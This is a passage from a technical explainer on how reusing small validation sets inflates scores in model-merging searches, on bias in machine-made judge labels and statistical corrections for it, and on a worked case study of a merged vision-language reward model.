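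The evidence comes from separate test images, where the soup reached 81.03% and the best single model 80.38%. The validation set had roughly 25,000 images, about 2% of ImageNet's training data, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 0.25 points. With 400 pairs, the standard error would be 2 points, and a gain of 0.65 points would be fewer than three pairs. An added model that made no real difference would still be accepted at least half the time, and each lucky acceptance could raise the validation score a little more.

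Evolutionary merging relies more heavily on the scores. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) combined a Japanese language model with mathematics models, giving each layer its own mixing weight and density. They tuned these settings against task scores with an evolutionary algorithm such as CMA-ES. According to *Model Merging* (2026), their search ran for 1,000 trials. The same work presents a method that cuts the computation needed for scoring by a factor of 50, enough to run such a search on one consumer graphics processor. This removes one of the practical limits on how often a team can reuse its validation set.

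*If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) optimises merges on a larger scale with CMA-ES, an algorithm that closely resembles the majority vote. In the paper's pseudocode, the algorithm centres each new batch of configurations on a weighted average of the best ones in the last batch. It also adjusts the size and direction of its next steps according to how the centre has moved.

Every batch is scored on the same validation set, so running more batches does not average out its sampling errors. If these 400 pairs happen to favour a heavier weight on layer 12, they favour it in every batch, and the centre can keep drifting in that direction.

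### Where the comparison breaks down

Although a merge averages weights rather than counting votes as the coin-flip procedure does, it can inherit its parents' luck in much the same way. Wortsman and colleagues compared averaging two models' weights with averaging their outputs, and found that the accuracies of the two methods rose and fell together as long as the models had trained at small or moderate learning rates. Averaging the outputs of reward models is, in turn, close to a vote in which the model with the larger gap between its two scores counts for more.

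The quality and similarity of the ingredients matter more. Fifty-eight coin flips nearly always split almost evenly, so a slight lean towards the right answer changes the outcome on many pairs. Good reward models from the same base agree on most pairs, usually by a wide margin, so the same lean changes very few outcomes. Mania and colleagues proved a version of this for adaptive searches. If all the candidates a search could reach are similar enough, the worst-case error grows with $\sqrt{\sqrt{k}/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{k/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

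A small search space also limits the bias. Suppose a team merges two models with a single mixing weight and considers 1,000 values of it. However the search uses earlier scores, it must end on one of those 1,000 merges, all of which the team could have listed beforehand. The bias therefore cannot exceed the average size of the largest error among them. For merges with about 75% accuracy on 400 pairs, that is 7 points if their errors are independent and about 3 if the correlation is 0.8. The real figure should be even lower because neighbouring mixing weights give almost identical reward models. Dwork and colleagues make the general point that if the data are sufficient for every member of a limited class, searching the class adaptively makes no difference.

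This protection disappears when every layer has its own settings. Sixty-four settings with ten values each give $10^{64}$ configurations. The bound $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ is then 17 standard errors, or 37 points on 400 pairs, which is more than the 25 points that a model with 75% accuracy has left to gain. A team that wants to search adaptively on a small validation set should therefore keep the number of settings low.

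Adaptive searches can find good merges with little validation data. *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a search that scores 10 random settings, then uses all earlier scores to choose each new one. After nine adaptive steps, it came within 0.59 points of the best result it eventually found. With 5% of the validation data, the search found a merge with test accuracy close to that of the merge found using all the data. This was a single run on one language model, and it is evidence only of low regret, because the test accuracy doesn't show how much the winner's validation score was inflated.

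### Counting the looks in one search

O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, used an adaptive merge search to build safety classifiers, which decide whether a prompt breaks a given policy. The search uses Thompson sampling, a method that picks its next trial at random but favours options that have done well. For each policy it works like this:

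1. Score the trained classifiers on a validation set and keep at most the best six.
2. Give each of the six a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, initially uniform. Draw a number from each distribution and rescale the six numbers to sum to 1. These are the mixing weights.
3. Merge the models with these weights, for example by TIES, and score the result on the validation set. The score is F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are truly unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags.
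4. Save the merge if it has the highest score so far.
5. Use the score to update the six distributions, then return to step 2, for up to 50 rounds.

Step 1 uses one look per trained classifier. *GeNeX* (2026), a study of validation overfitting, implies a higher count, because developers often also use validation scores to pick the best checkpoint within each training run. Ten runs with 20 checkpoints each make 200 looks before any merging starts, and the search can add another 50. O'Neill and colleagues tried four merging methods, so choosing among them by validation score would bring the number of merged candidates to 200. They also compared Thompson sampling with random search, which could double that number.

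The number of looks does not measure how strongly the scores steer the search, though. Each distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. Raising $\alpha$ shifts the distribution towards 1, and raising $\beta$ shifts it towards 0. If a merge scores $\ell$ and model $j$ had weight $w_j$ in it, the update is

$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j + \ell\, w_j, \qquad \beta_j \leftarrow \beta_j + (1-\ell)\, w_j$$

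For a model with a weight of 0.3, a score of 0.90 adds 0.270 to $\alpha$ and 0.030 to $\beta$, while a score of 0.86 would add 0.258 and 0.042. This four-point difference is large for such merges, but it hardly affects the next draw.

The paper's pseudocode uses a different update, in which the scores have even less influence on which models get more weight. Every model in the mix receives the same increase, whatever its weight, so the six distributions stay identical. As they narrow, the mixing weights drift towards an equal average. O'Neill and colleagues report that Thompson sampling consistently beat random search. If they ran the pseudocode as printed, this advantage may come from moving towards equal weights rather than from learning which models are best. With either update, far less information leaks from the validation set into the candidates than with the majority vote.

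The ordinary winner's curse still applies. On seven public test sets, the final merged classifiers averaged 90.76, compared with 90.48 for the best unmerged version, a gain of 0.28 points. If 50 equally good merges were tested on 400 validation prompts, with 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, the best would score about 1.5 points too high by luck. The search may well have found a real improvement, but a validation set of that size could not have measured it.

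### Limits that no scoring method can avoid

Instead of reporting exact validation scores, a team could add noise to the scores or hide some of them. Later sections describe methods that do this. Two results in theoretical computer science limit what any such method can achieve.

Suppose someone holds $n$ examples and must answer questions about the population they came from, such as how often a given reward model is right. If the questions are all fixed in advance, the plain sample average stays accurate for a number of questions that grows almost exponentially with $n$. When questions can depend on earlier answers, the limit is much lower. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no method that runs in a reasonable time can stay accurate for more than about $n^3$ such questions in the worst case. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered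 the limit to order $n^2$ in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. That is close to the best possible result, because Dwork and colleagues had already found a practical method that handles about $n^2$ questions by adding noise.

Both proofs describe a questioner who works out which examples are in the hidden sample. Both use fingerprinting codes, which computer scientists invented to catch film pirates. A distributor puts a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, so that if several customers blend their copies, the distributor can still identify at least one of them. In Hardt and Ullman's proof, the questions act as the marks. Accurate answers must draw on the hidden examples, and after about $n^2$ questions they reveal one example. The questioner then leaves that example out of later questions and repeats the process. Once the questioner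 knows nearly all the examples, they can easily ask a question for which the sample gives a badly wrong answer.

The results assume, as modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also require data with many possible values, a condition that text easily meets. A similar limit holds even with unlimited computing power when the data has very many features.

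For 400 pairs, $n^2$ is 160,000, but the theorems do not specify the constants, so this is not a safe number of reuses. A search with a few hundred merges is well below that scale, and its designers are not trying to reconstruct the validation set. The theorems rule out a scoring method that would let a team reuse the same pairs forever, whatever the team did with the answers, but they do not rule out methods that protect a few hundred reuses.

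### Why scores by category make reuse riskier

Reward model benchmarks usually report separate scores for categories such as mathematics, chat and safety. Developers find these scores useful, but the scores also give a search more to adapt to. A team may also be tempted to combine the candidate that scored best on mathematics with the one that scored best on chat.

If 58 candidates each have a true accuracy of 75% and their errors are independent, the best overall score on 400 validation pairs will be about 80%. Suppose the pairs are split into five categories of 80, and a combined system sends each prompt to the candidate with the highest score in its category. The standard error within each category is 4.8 points, compared with 2.2 for the full set, so the system scores about 86% on the validation set, although its true accuracy is still 75%. If the candidates' errors have a correlation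 of 0.8, the best candidate scores about 77% and the combined system about 80%.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied this problem for benchmarks in general. If a benchmark has one overall score and only clear new records are announced, the test set needs to grow only with $\log k$ as developers submit $k$ models, even if they adapt to every announcement. If a benchmark has several categories, users may weight them differently. More submissions then set a record under at least one weighting, and each announcement reveals a little more about the test set.

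Allouah and Duchi proved that if users can choose any weighting, the required test set can grow with $\sqrt{k}$ even when the number of categories is only proportional to $\log k$. The number of safe reuses then falls from exponential in $n$ to order $n^2$, the same scale as in Steinke and Ullman's result. Announcing only which model won, without its score, does not prevent this loss. Restricting users to one category at a time helps much more, because about $k$ categories are then needed to cause the same loss.

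They also tried the majority vote on records from four real language model benchmarks. Instead of random predictors, they used routers, which send each prompt to one of two good language models at random. They submitted up to 32,768 routers and built a final one from a vote of those that had done well. In one version, the benchmark announced only new records for the overall score. In the other, it released the category scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten in every category. They repeated each experiment 250 times and checked the results on held-out questions:

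| Feedback | Gap between reused and held-out scores | Final router ranked first only on the reused questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall records only | 4.1 points | 48.5% of trials |
| Category scores | 8.4 points | 95.2% of trials |

Both columns are averages over the four benchmarks, and the gap is the 90th percentile across trials. On HELM Lite, one of the benchmarks, category scores raised the rate of false winners from 0.8% to 99.2%. The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions.

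The majority vote worked even with two strong models because a router can choose between them separately for every prompt, which a merge with one mixing weight cannot do. The attack was also deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

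## What machine-made labels do to the comparison

The calculations so far treat every validation label as correct. But a machine labeller, which most papers call a judge, makes mistakes, so a candidate's score measures only how often it agrees with the labeller. Random mistakes make the best candidate harder to find. If some candidates repeat the labeller's mistakes more than others, the wrong candidate can win no matter how many pairs the team adds.

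### Random mistakes

Let $a$ be a candidate's human-label accuracy and $e$ the labeller's error rate, the share of pairs on which its label differs from the one careful people would give. (The $e$ in the earlier formulas stood for sampling noise.) Suppose the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the candidate's. The candidate matches the machine label when both are right or both are wrong, so its fresh-data accuracy is

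$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If machine-made labels are wrong at rate $e$, every real gap between candidates is multiplied by $1-2e$. With an error rate of 20%, candidates with accuracies of 75% and 73% on human labels would have accuracies of 65.0% and 63.8% on fresh machine-labelled data, so a gap of 2 points becomes 1.2. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version with two separate error rates.

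The sampling noise in the comparison does not shrink with the gap. Two candidates disagree on a pair when they choose different responses, whatever the label says, so their disagreement rate $d$ is the same with machine labels as with human ones. The number of pairs needed to detect a gap is proportional to $d$ divided by the gap squared, and it therefore rises by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$:

| Labeller's error rate | What remains of a 2-point gap | Increase in pairs needed |
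|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.8 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.4 | 25 times |

If two candidates disagree on 7.5% of pairs, a 2-point gap equals two standard errors with about 750 human-labelled pairs. With machine labels that are wrong 20% of the time, it takes about 2,080 pairs.

Random mistakes also make the winner more a matter of luck. In the earlier example, with 58 candidates, 400 pairs and true accuracies with a standard deviation of 1 point, luck accounts for 48% of the winner's lead over the average candidate when the labels are correct. With a 20% error rate, the spread shrinks to 0.6 points and luck accounts for 72% of the lead. The average loss in human-label accuracy from picking the wrong candidate rises from about 0.65 points to 1.1. More pairs would still solve the problem, because random mistakes don't change the true order of the candidates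 as long as the labeller is right more than half the time.

### Mistakes that a candidate shares

Suppose again that the labeller is wrong on 20% of pairs. Candidate A has a human-label accuracy of 74%, both on the pairs that the labeller gets right and on those it gets wrong. Candidate B has 72% overall, but it makes the same choice as the labeller on 60% of the labeller's mistakes. Out of 1,000 pairs, the results are:

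| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 800 pairs with correct labels | 592 | 640 |
| Right on the 200 pairs with wrong labels | 148 | 80 |
| Human-label accuracy | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Matches the wrong label | 52 | 120 |
| Score with machine labels | 64.4% | 76.0% |

B's measured score is 11.6 points higher than A's, although A is 2 points better. A would score higher in fewer than one in a thousand draws of 400 pairs, and a larger validation set would make that even less likely.

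If $c$ is the share of the labeller's mistakes that a candidate repeats, then

$$\text{fresh-data accuracy} = a + e\,(2c-1)$$

When the labeller is wrong, the comparison marks a candidate correct for repeating the mistake and wrong for avoiding it. B ties with A once it repeats 5 percentage points more of the labeller's mistakes than A does. On 400 pairs, of which the labeller gets 80 wrong, that is four extra mistakes.

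A labeller that is weaker than the candidates can reverse their order completely. Suppose the labeller is right on 80% of pairs, and two candidates are right on all of those plus some of the pairs it gets wrong, for human-label accuracies of 85% and 90%. Against the labeller's answers, the first candidate scores 95% and the second 90%, because each pair that a candidate gets right and the labeller gets wrong counts as an error. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this result for any set of candidates that improve on the labeller in this way. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt also re-ranked ten leading language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using Llama-3 70B's answers instead of the correct ones. The ranking changed substantially, even though Llama-3 70B was right 79% of the time.

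Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that machine-made labels reversed the ranking of two models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Gemma 4 31B belongs to the same family as the model it underrated, so a judge's mistakes do not always favour models from its own family.

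### Where shared mistakes come from

The most obvious source of shared mistakes is training data. A reward model trained on a labeller's choices learns to reproduce them, including the wrong ones. If the same labeller marks the validation set, those mistakes count as correct answers. The general reward model behind DogeRM, for example, learned from GPT-4's preferences, so a validation set labelled by GPT-4 would probably overstate its accuracy. A merge search could make this worse, since giving more weight to a parent trained on the labeller's choices may raise the merged model's score by making it repeat more of the labeller's mistakes.

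Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a similar problem in models that write responses. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set. The three large models then compared the students' answers to 1,305 questions from two benchmarks.

The leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the rates that both judges in a comparison give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over both judges. For students built on Mistral 7B, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for LLaMA and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and LLaMA. The score would miss a bias that both judges share, so the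 near-zero result does not prove that GPT-4o and LLaMA are fair.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Model trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Model trained on the judge's answers, then given different prompts | 22.3% |
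| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The leakage score also rose with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and no share was clearly safe. Using another model from the same family therefore reduces the problem, but a model trained on the labeller's outputs can be nearly as biased as the labeller.

The experiment closest to reward model training used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When the students learned from the judges' preference labels this way, the leakage score was only 5.2%. This is encouraging, but the score measures how much a judge likes a student's writing. A reward model repeats the labeller's choices between responses that other models wrote, so the score is weak evidence of what share of the labeller's mistakes a reward model would repeat.

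Li and colleagues also checked GPT-4 against human labels, on pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 disagreed with people 17.8 percentage points more often when they preferred the other response than when they preferred the one from the GPT-4-trained model. Instructing GPT-4 to avoid bias did not help (the difference was 18.3 points), but adjusting its scores with a separate held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

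Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits but keep the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges recognised their own students' writing at close to chance, although a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82% of the time. Asking a labeller whether it recognises a response is therefore a poor test for this bias.

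Judges also favour their own writing. Li and colleagues compared model ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, with ranks based on human votes. The GPT-4 model ranked one place higher under its own judgement, and three Vicuna models trained on related data ranked 1.33 places higher on average. With so few models, this is weak evidence about the size of either effect. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later work that links self-preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, and not only to which model family wrote it. If so, switching to a labeller from another company may leave some of the bias.

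Length bias can also cause shared mistakes, because a reward model can learn from almost any source to prefer long responses. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a 2024 benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours the longer response. This baseline matched human votes on 59.8% of pairs with hard prompts, more than some trained reward models did. But on questions where a program could check the answers, it picked the correct one only 46% of the time. Human voters evidently liked longer responses too, so people's quick votes don't reliably reveal length bias. To check for it, a team needs labels from people who take time to examine the answers.

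### How often labellers agree with people

Frick and colleagues found that model judges agreed with human votes on the same hard prompts 63% to 69% of the time. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested a newer judge, GPT-5.2, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous responses. The error rates they report imply that GPT-5.2 agreed with users about 73% of the time when Claude Opus 4 faced Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 56% when Claude Opus 4 faced Qwen3-235B. Each of these two figures comes from fewer than 50 pairs and could easily be off by more than 10 points.

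Agreement tends to be higher when labellers have a clear standard to apply. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), judges and annotators decided whether a response broke a particular rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9%. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports 90% to 93% agreement between GPT-5.6-Sol and human annotators who graded factual answers. High agreement on tasks like these does not show that the same labeller would be as reliable at choosing the better of two chat responses.

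When a labeller disagrees with one voter, the voter may be the one who is wrong. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 result that two people agreed on 81% of pairs when neither called a tie. If people err independently, each departs from the consensus about 11% of the time. A labeller that matched 73% of such votes would then be wrong on about 21% of pairs, close to the 20% in the examples above. This conversion is rough because the 81% and 73% come from different prompts and voters.

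Comparing a labeller with a majority vote raises its apparent agreement because the vote has already removed some individual noise. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gives this caution when reporting that judges agreed with the human majority more than individual people agreed with each other.

Agreement among several machine labellers is weaker evidence, since they can make the same mistakes. In *MindTailor*, pairs of judges from different developers agreed on 82% to 91% of comparisons without ties, but this does not show how often they were right. *LLMAdBench* (2026) combined eight judges by majority vote on human preference pairs about advertising in model responses. The vote was less accurate than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. For a team with a limited budget, a few hundred human labels may help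 more than several extra machine labellers.

### Correcting for the labeller's error rates

If people label some of the validation pairs, the team can estimate how the labeller's mistakes affect each candidate. The oldest correction comes from disease screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. For one candidate, let $q_1$ be how often the labeller is right on pairs that the candidate gets right, and $q_0$ how often it is right on pairs that the candidate gets wrong. If $\hat p$ is the candidate's score with machine labels, its estimated human-label accuracy is

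$$\hat a = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For A, both rates are 80%, and the formula corrects the measured 64.4% to 74%. For B, $q_1$ is 88.9% and $q_0$ is 57.1%, because the labeller tends to be wrong where B is wrong. The formula corrects B's measured 76% to 72%. If a team used the labeller's overall accuracy of 80% for both of B's rates, it would estimate B's accuracy at 93%, and the correction would increase B's false lead.

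Fiedler found the same problem in the biology comparison. Using one set of error rates for both models widened the false gap from −12.7 to −33.0 points with one judge, and from −11.5 to −21.8 with the other. Using separate rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the 95% intervals were about 100 points wide. The denominator $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is close to zero when a labeller can barely tell a candidate's right choices from its wrong ones, and dividing by it magnifies sampling error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary across types of output.

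Lee and colleagues defend the 1978 formula because it still works when the human-labelled pairs are easier or harder than the rest, provided the labeller's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results show that these rates can differ from one model to the next.

Estimating separate rates for models that write responses takes a lot of human labeling, because people have to label each new model's answers. Reward models all choose between the same two responses in each pair, so one human label per pair works for every candidate. A team can therefore estimate separate rates for all 58 candidates from the same few hundred labels.

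### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the score without dividing by anything. It takes the candidate's score on many machine-labelled pairs and subtracts the average amount by which machine labels overstate its accuracy, measured on a smaller set with both kinds of label. Let $\hat s = 1$ when the candidate matches the machine label and $s = 1$ when it matches the human label, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ machine-labelled pairs and $h$ pairs with both labels, the estimate is

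$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat s_i \;-\; \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\big(\hat s_j - s_j\big)$$

Suppose B scores 76% on 2,000 machine-labelled pairs. On another 200 pairs that have both machine and human labels, B matches the machine label 150 times (75%) and the human label 141 times (70.5%). The machine labels overstate B's accuracy on these pairs by 4.5 points, and subtracting that from 76% gives a corrected estimate of 71.5%.

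The estimate is unbiased if the 200 pairs are a random sample, but it can still be imprecise. The difference $\hat s - s$ is nonzero on exactly the pairs the labeller gets wrong, so a 20% error rate leaves a lot of noise. The standard error is about 3.3 points, compared with 3.2 if the team used only the 200 human labels.

A tuned version, known as PPI++, solves this by giving the machine labels only as much weight as they deserve:

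$$\hat a_\lambda = \bar s_h + \lambda\,\big(\bar{\hat s}_N - \bar{\hat s}_h\big)$$

Here $\bar s_h$ is the score with human labels, and the bracket is the difference between the machine-label scores on the two sets. The best weight depends on how closely $s$ and $\hat s$ vary together. For B it is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 71.0% with a standard error of 2.8 points. This is about as precise as an estimate from 254 human labels alone, though it uses only 200.

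In Fiedler's biology comparison, the tuned method got the direction right but exaggerated the gap, estimating it at 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for a tenth of the pairs. Their 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the 1978 correction, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference, and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. The ordinary formula would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so the machine labels seem to have added little.

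In the example of A and B, 200 human labels could not establish that A is better, because the standard error of the difference would be at least 2.4 points. The same labels would usually be enough to show that B's 11.6-point lead is false. A team that picks the highest of many corrected scores also faces the winner's curse again, and most of the noise now comes from the small human-labelled set.

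### How much human labelling a labeller can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat the tuned estimator when it has only these scores and a random sample of human labels. Even with unlimited machine labels, the most it can do is multiply the effective number of human labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\hat s$. If the labeller is no more accurate than the candidate, $\gamma^2$ is at most one half, so machine labels can at best double the value of the human ones. The reason is easiest to see in the pairs where the candidate and the labeller disagree. When the candidate is at least as accurate as the labeller, at least half of those disagreements are the labeller's mistakes, so a disagreement is poor evidence that the candidate is wrong.

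The limit is higher if the labeller is better than the candidate. If the labeller makes a fraction $f$ as many mistakes, the limit is $2/f$. B makes 28 mistakes per 100 pairs and the labeller makes 20, so the limit is 2.8. But the gain with unlimited machine labels would be only 1.3, because B repeats so many of the labeller's mistakes that its machine score carries little information about its real accuracy.

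High agreement between the labeller and people does not guarantee any gain. Suppose a candidate matches the human labels on 90% of pairs and the machine labels on 90%, and that matching one is independent of matching the other. The labeller then agrees with the human labels on 82% of pairs, but its labels don't save any human labelling.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the possible gain was usually less than a factor of two, and often much less. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chat responses with expert labels, the gain from GPT-4's judgements never reached two. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its final answers helped somewhat, but the gain was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The limit does not rule out larger savings where judging is much easier than the task itself,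 or where a team can train a specialised labeller.

Later work mostly supports the limit. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the tuned estimator by a different route, showing that for right-or-wrong scores and large samples, no standard method is more precise. Lee and colleagues found that, with equal error rates and unlimited machine labels, the 1978 correction can be more precise than the same human labels alone only if the labeller is right more than about 85% of the time. At 90%, the correction helps only for candidates with accuracies between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena pairs was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, so a team has to check its labeller on its own kind of pairs.

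## A published merge search on 400 machine-labelled pairs

*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares dozens of candidate merges on a small validation set with machine-made labels. It reports the validation score of every candidate, so readers can estimate how much of the winners' lead was luck.

### The search

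The goal was a reward model that could judge answers about images. Preference pairs with images are expensive to collect, while good text reward models are free to download but cannot process images. Each merge therefore used a vision model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, and one of two text reward models, Tulu-2.5 or Tulu-3. All three models descend from Llama-3.1-8B. The merge combined the two parents' internal layers and kept the vision model's image-processing parts and the reward model's scoring layer.

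The search covered five merging methods. Weighted averaging and task arithmetic were each tested with mixing weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, or 11 settings per method. TIES, DARE with task arithmetic, and DARE with TIES were each tested with three weights (0.5, 0.7 and 1.0) at four densities (0.2 to 0.8), or 12 settings per method. The total was 58 merges for each reward model. This was a grid search, so the formulas for a fixed list of candidates apply.

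For each method, Li and colleagues kept the setting with the highest score on 400 pairs from the RLAIF-V dataset. They broke ties by scoring the tied settings on 100 more pairs, where the standard error is 5 points. They then tested the selected settings on separate benchmarks and found that the best settings differed between benchmarks. They acknowledge that they did not study the choice of validation set in depth and call for better-curated sets.

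### How RLAIF-V labels a pair

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, built their dataset to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image. They label pairs like this:

1. A model writes several responses to the same image and prompt. Only the random seed changes, so the responses are similar in style.
2. A language model splits each response into separate factual claims, such as the time shown on a clock.
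3. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, and an open vision model gives a probability for each answer.
4. The response loses one point for every claim where "no" is more probable than "yes".
5. The response with the higher score gets the better label.

They also drop some pairs so that the preferred and rejected responses have nearly the same average length.

People agreed with 96.7% of the labels when Yu and colleagues used the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT as the labeller, and with 90.0% when they used the smaller OmniLMM 12B. Agreement was only 66.7% when the labeller gave each response one overall score instead of splitting it into claims. The first two figures are high for machine labels, but a label counted as correct whenever the preferred response was at least as good as the other, so a pair of equally good responses could never count as an error, even though its label was arbitrary.

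### Scores close to guessing

The table gives the average and best validation scores for each method, in percent:

| Method (settings) | Tulu-2.5 average | Tulu-2.5 best | Tulu-3 average | Tulu-3 best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted averaging (11) | 49.4 | 52.5 | 49.8 | 52.0 |
| Task arithmetic (11) | 53.3 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 55.3 |
| TIES (12) | 52.4 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| DARE + task arithmetic (12) | 53.7 | **56.5** | 53.1 | **58.0** |
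| DARE + TIES (12) | 53.4 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 56.8 |
| All 58 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 52.4 | 58.0 |

Even the best merges agreed with the labels only slightly more often than chance. At this accuracy, the standard error on 400 pairs is 2.5 points. If all 58 merges were equally good and made independent errors, the best would score about 5.8 points above the average. The best merges beat the average by 4.0 points with Tulu-2.5 and 5.6 with Tulu-3, so luck alone could explain both leads.

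If all 58 merges had chosen at random in each pair, the best would have reached 56.5% in about a quarter of validation sets and 58.0% in about one in twenty.

One of the merges should score close to chance because of how it is built. With a weight of zero, task arithmetic adds nothing to the starting model, so the merge combines the internal layers of plain Llama-3.1-8B with a scoring layer trained for a different model. With Tulu-2.5, this merge scored 55.3%, and only six of the 58 merges scored higher. It tied with a weight of 1.0 for the best task arithmetic score, then lost the tiebreak on the 100 extra pairs. If it had won, the paper's task arithmetic result would have come from a merge without any task vectors. The Tulu-3 merge built the same way scored 49.3%.

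### Why the differences are not all noise

The figure of 5.8 points assumes independent errors. These merges share parents, so luck alone should produce a smaller lead, and the figure therefore doesn't show that all 58 merges were equally good.

TIES is the clearest case. Its scores at weights 0.5 and 1.0 are identical for both reward models at all four densities. This is probably because the merging software divides the combined change by the sum of the weights, so two equal weights cancel out. If so, the 12 TIES settings are effectively four. Scores at weight 0.7 differ from the others by at most four pairs, perhaps because multiplying by 0.7 causes small rounding errors that multiplying by 0.5 or 1.0 does not. With Tulu-3, the winning TIES setting had a weight of 0.7 and beat the same density at the other two weights by one pair out of 400, so if this explanation is right, it won because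 of rounding errors.

The mixing weight does seem to matter for the two DARE methods. Here are their validation scores, averaged over the four densities:

| Weight | Tulu-2.5, DARE + task arithmetic | Tulu-2.5, DARE + TIES | Tulu-3, DARE + task arithmetic | Tulu-3, DARE + TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.5 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 52.5 |
| 0.5 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 52.9 |

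In all four columns, a weight of 1.0 beats 0.5 by 3 to 5 points. Density has much less effect. Averaged over both DARE methods and all three weights, the best and worst densities differ by only 1.1 points with Tulu-2.5 and 1.4 with Tulu-3. With Tulu-2.5, the average rises slightly as density falls, but with Tulu-3 it follows no steady trend.

With Tulu-3, the highest single score was 58.0%, from DARE with task arithmetic at weight 1.0 and density 0.2. The other three densities at that weight averaged 55.3%, so the 58.0% looks partly like luck and is weak evidence that a low density is important. Averaging over densities also removes the apparent advantage of task arithmetic over TIES. At weight 1.0, DARE with TIES is then ahead by a fraction of a point for both reward models, which is far too little to act on. From these scores, a team could reasonably choose DARE with a weight of 1.0, but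 not a particular version or density.

Averaging the scores of neighbouring settings also reduces the noise from DARE's random deletions, because each reported score comes from a single draw.

It cannot remove an error that all the neighbours share. If these 400 pairs happen to favour heavier weights, they do so at every density, and probably for both reward models. The test results are mixed on this point. For DARE with task arithmetic and Tulu-2.5, Li and colleagues found that a weight of 1.0 was best on one part of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of expert-level questions with images. On VL-RewardBench, which resembles the validation data more closely, the weight made no significant difference.

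### How much of the lead was luck

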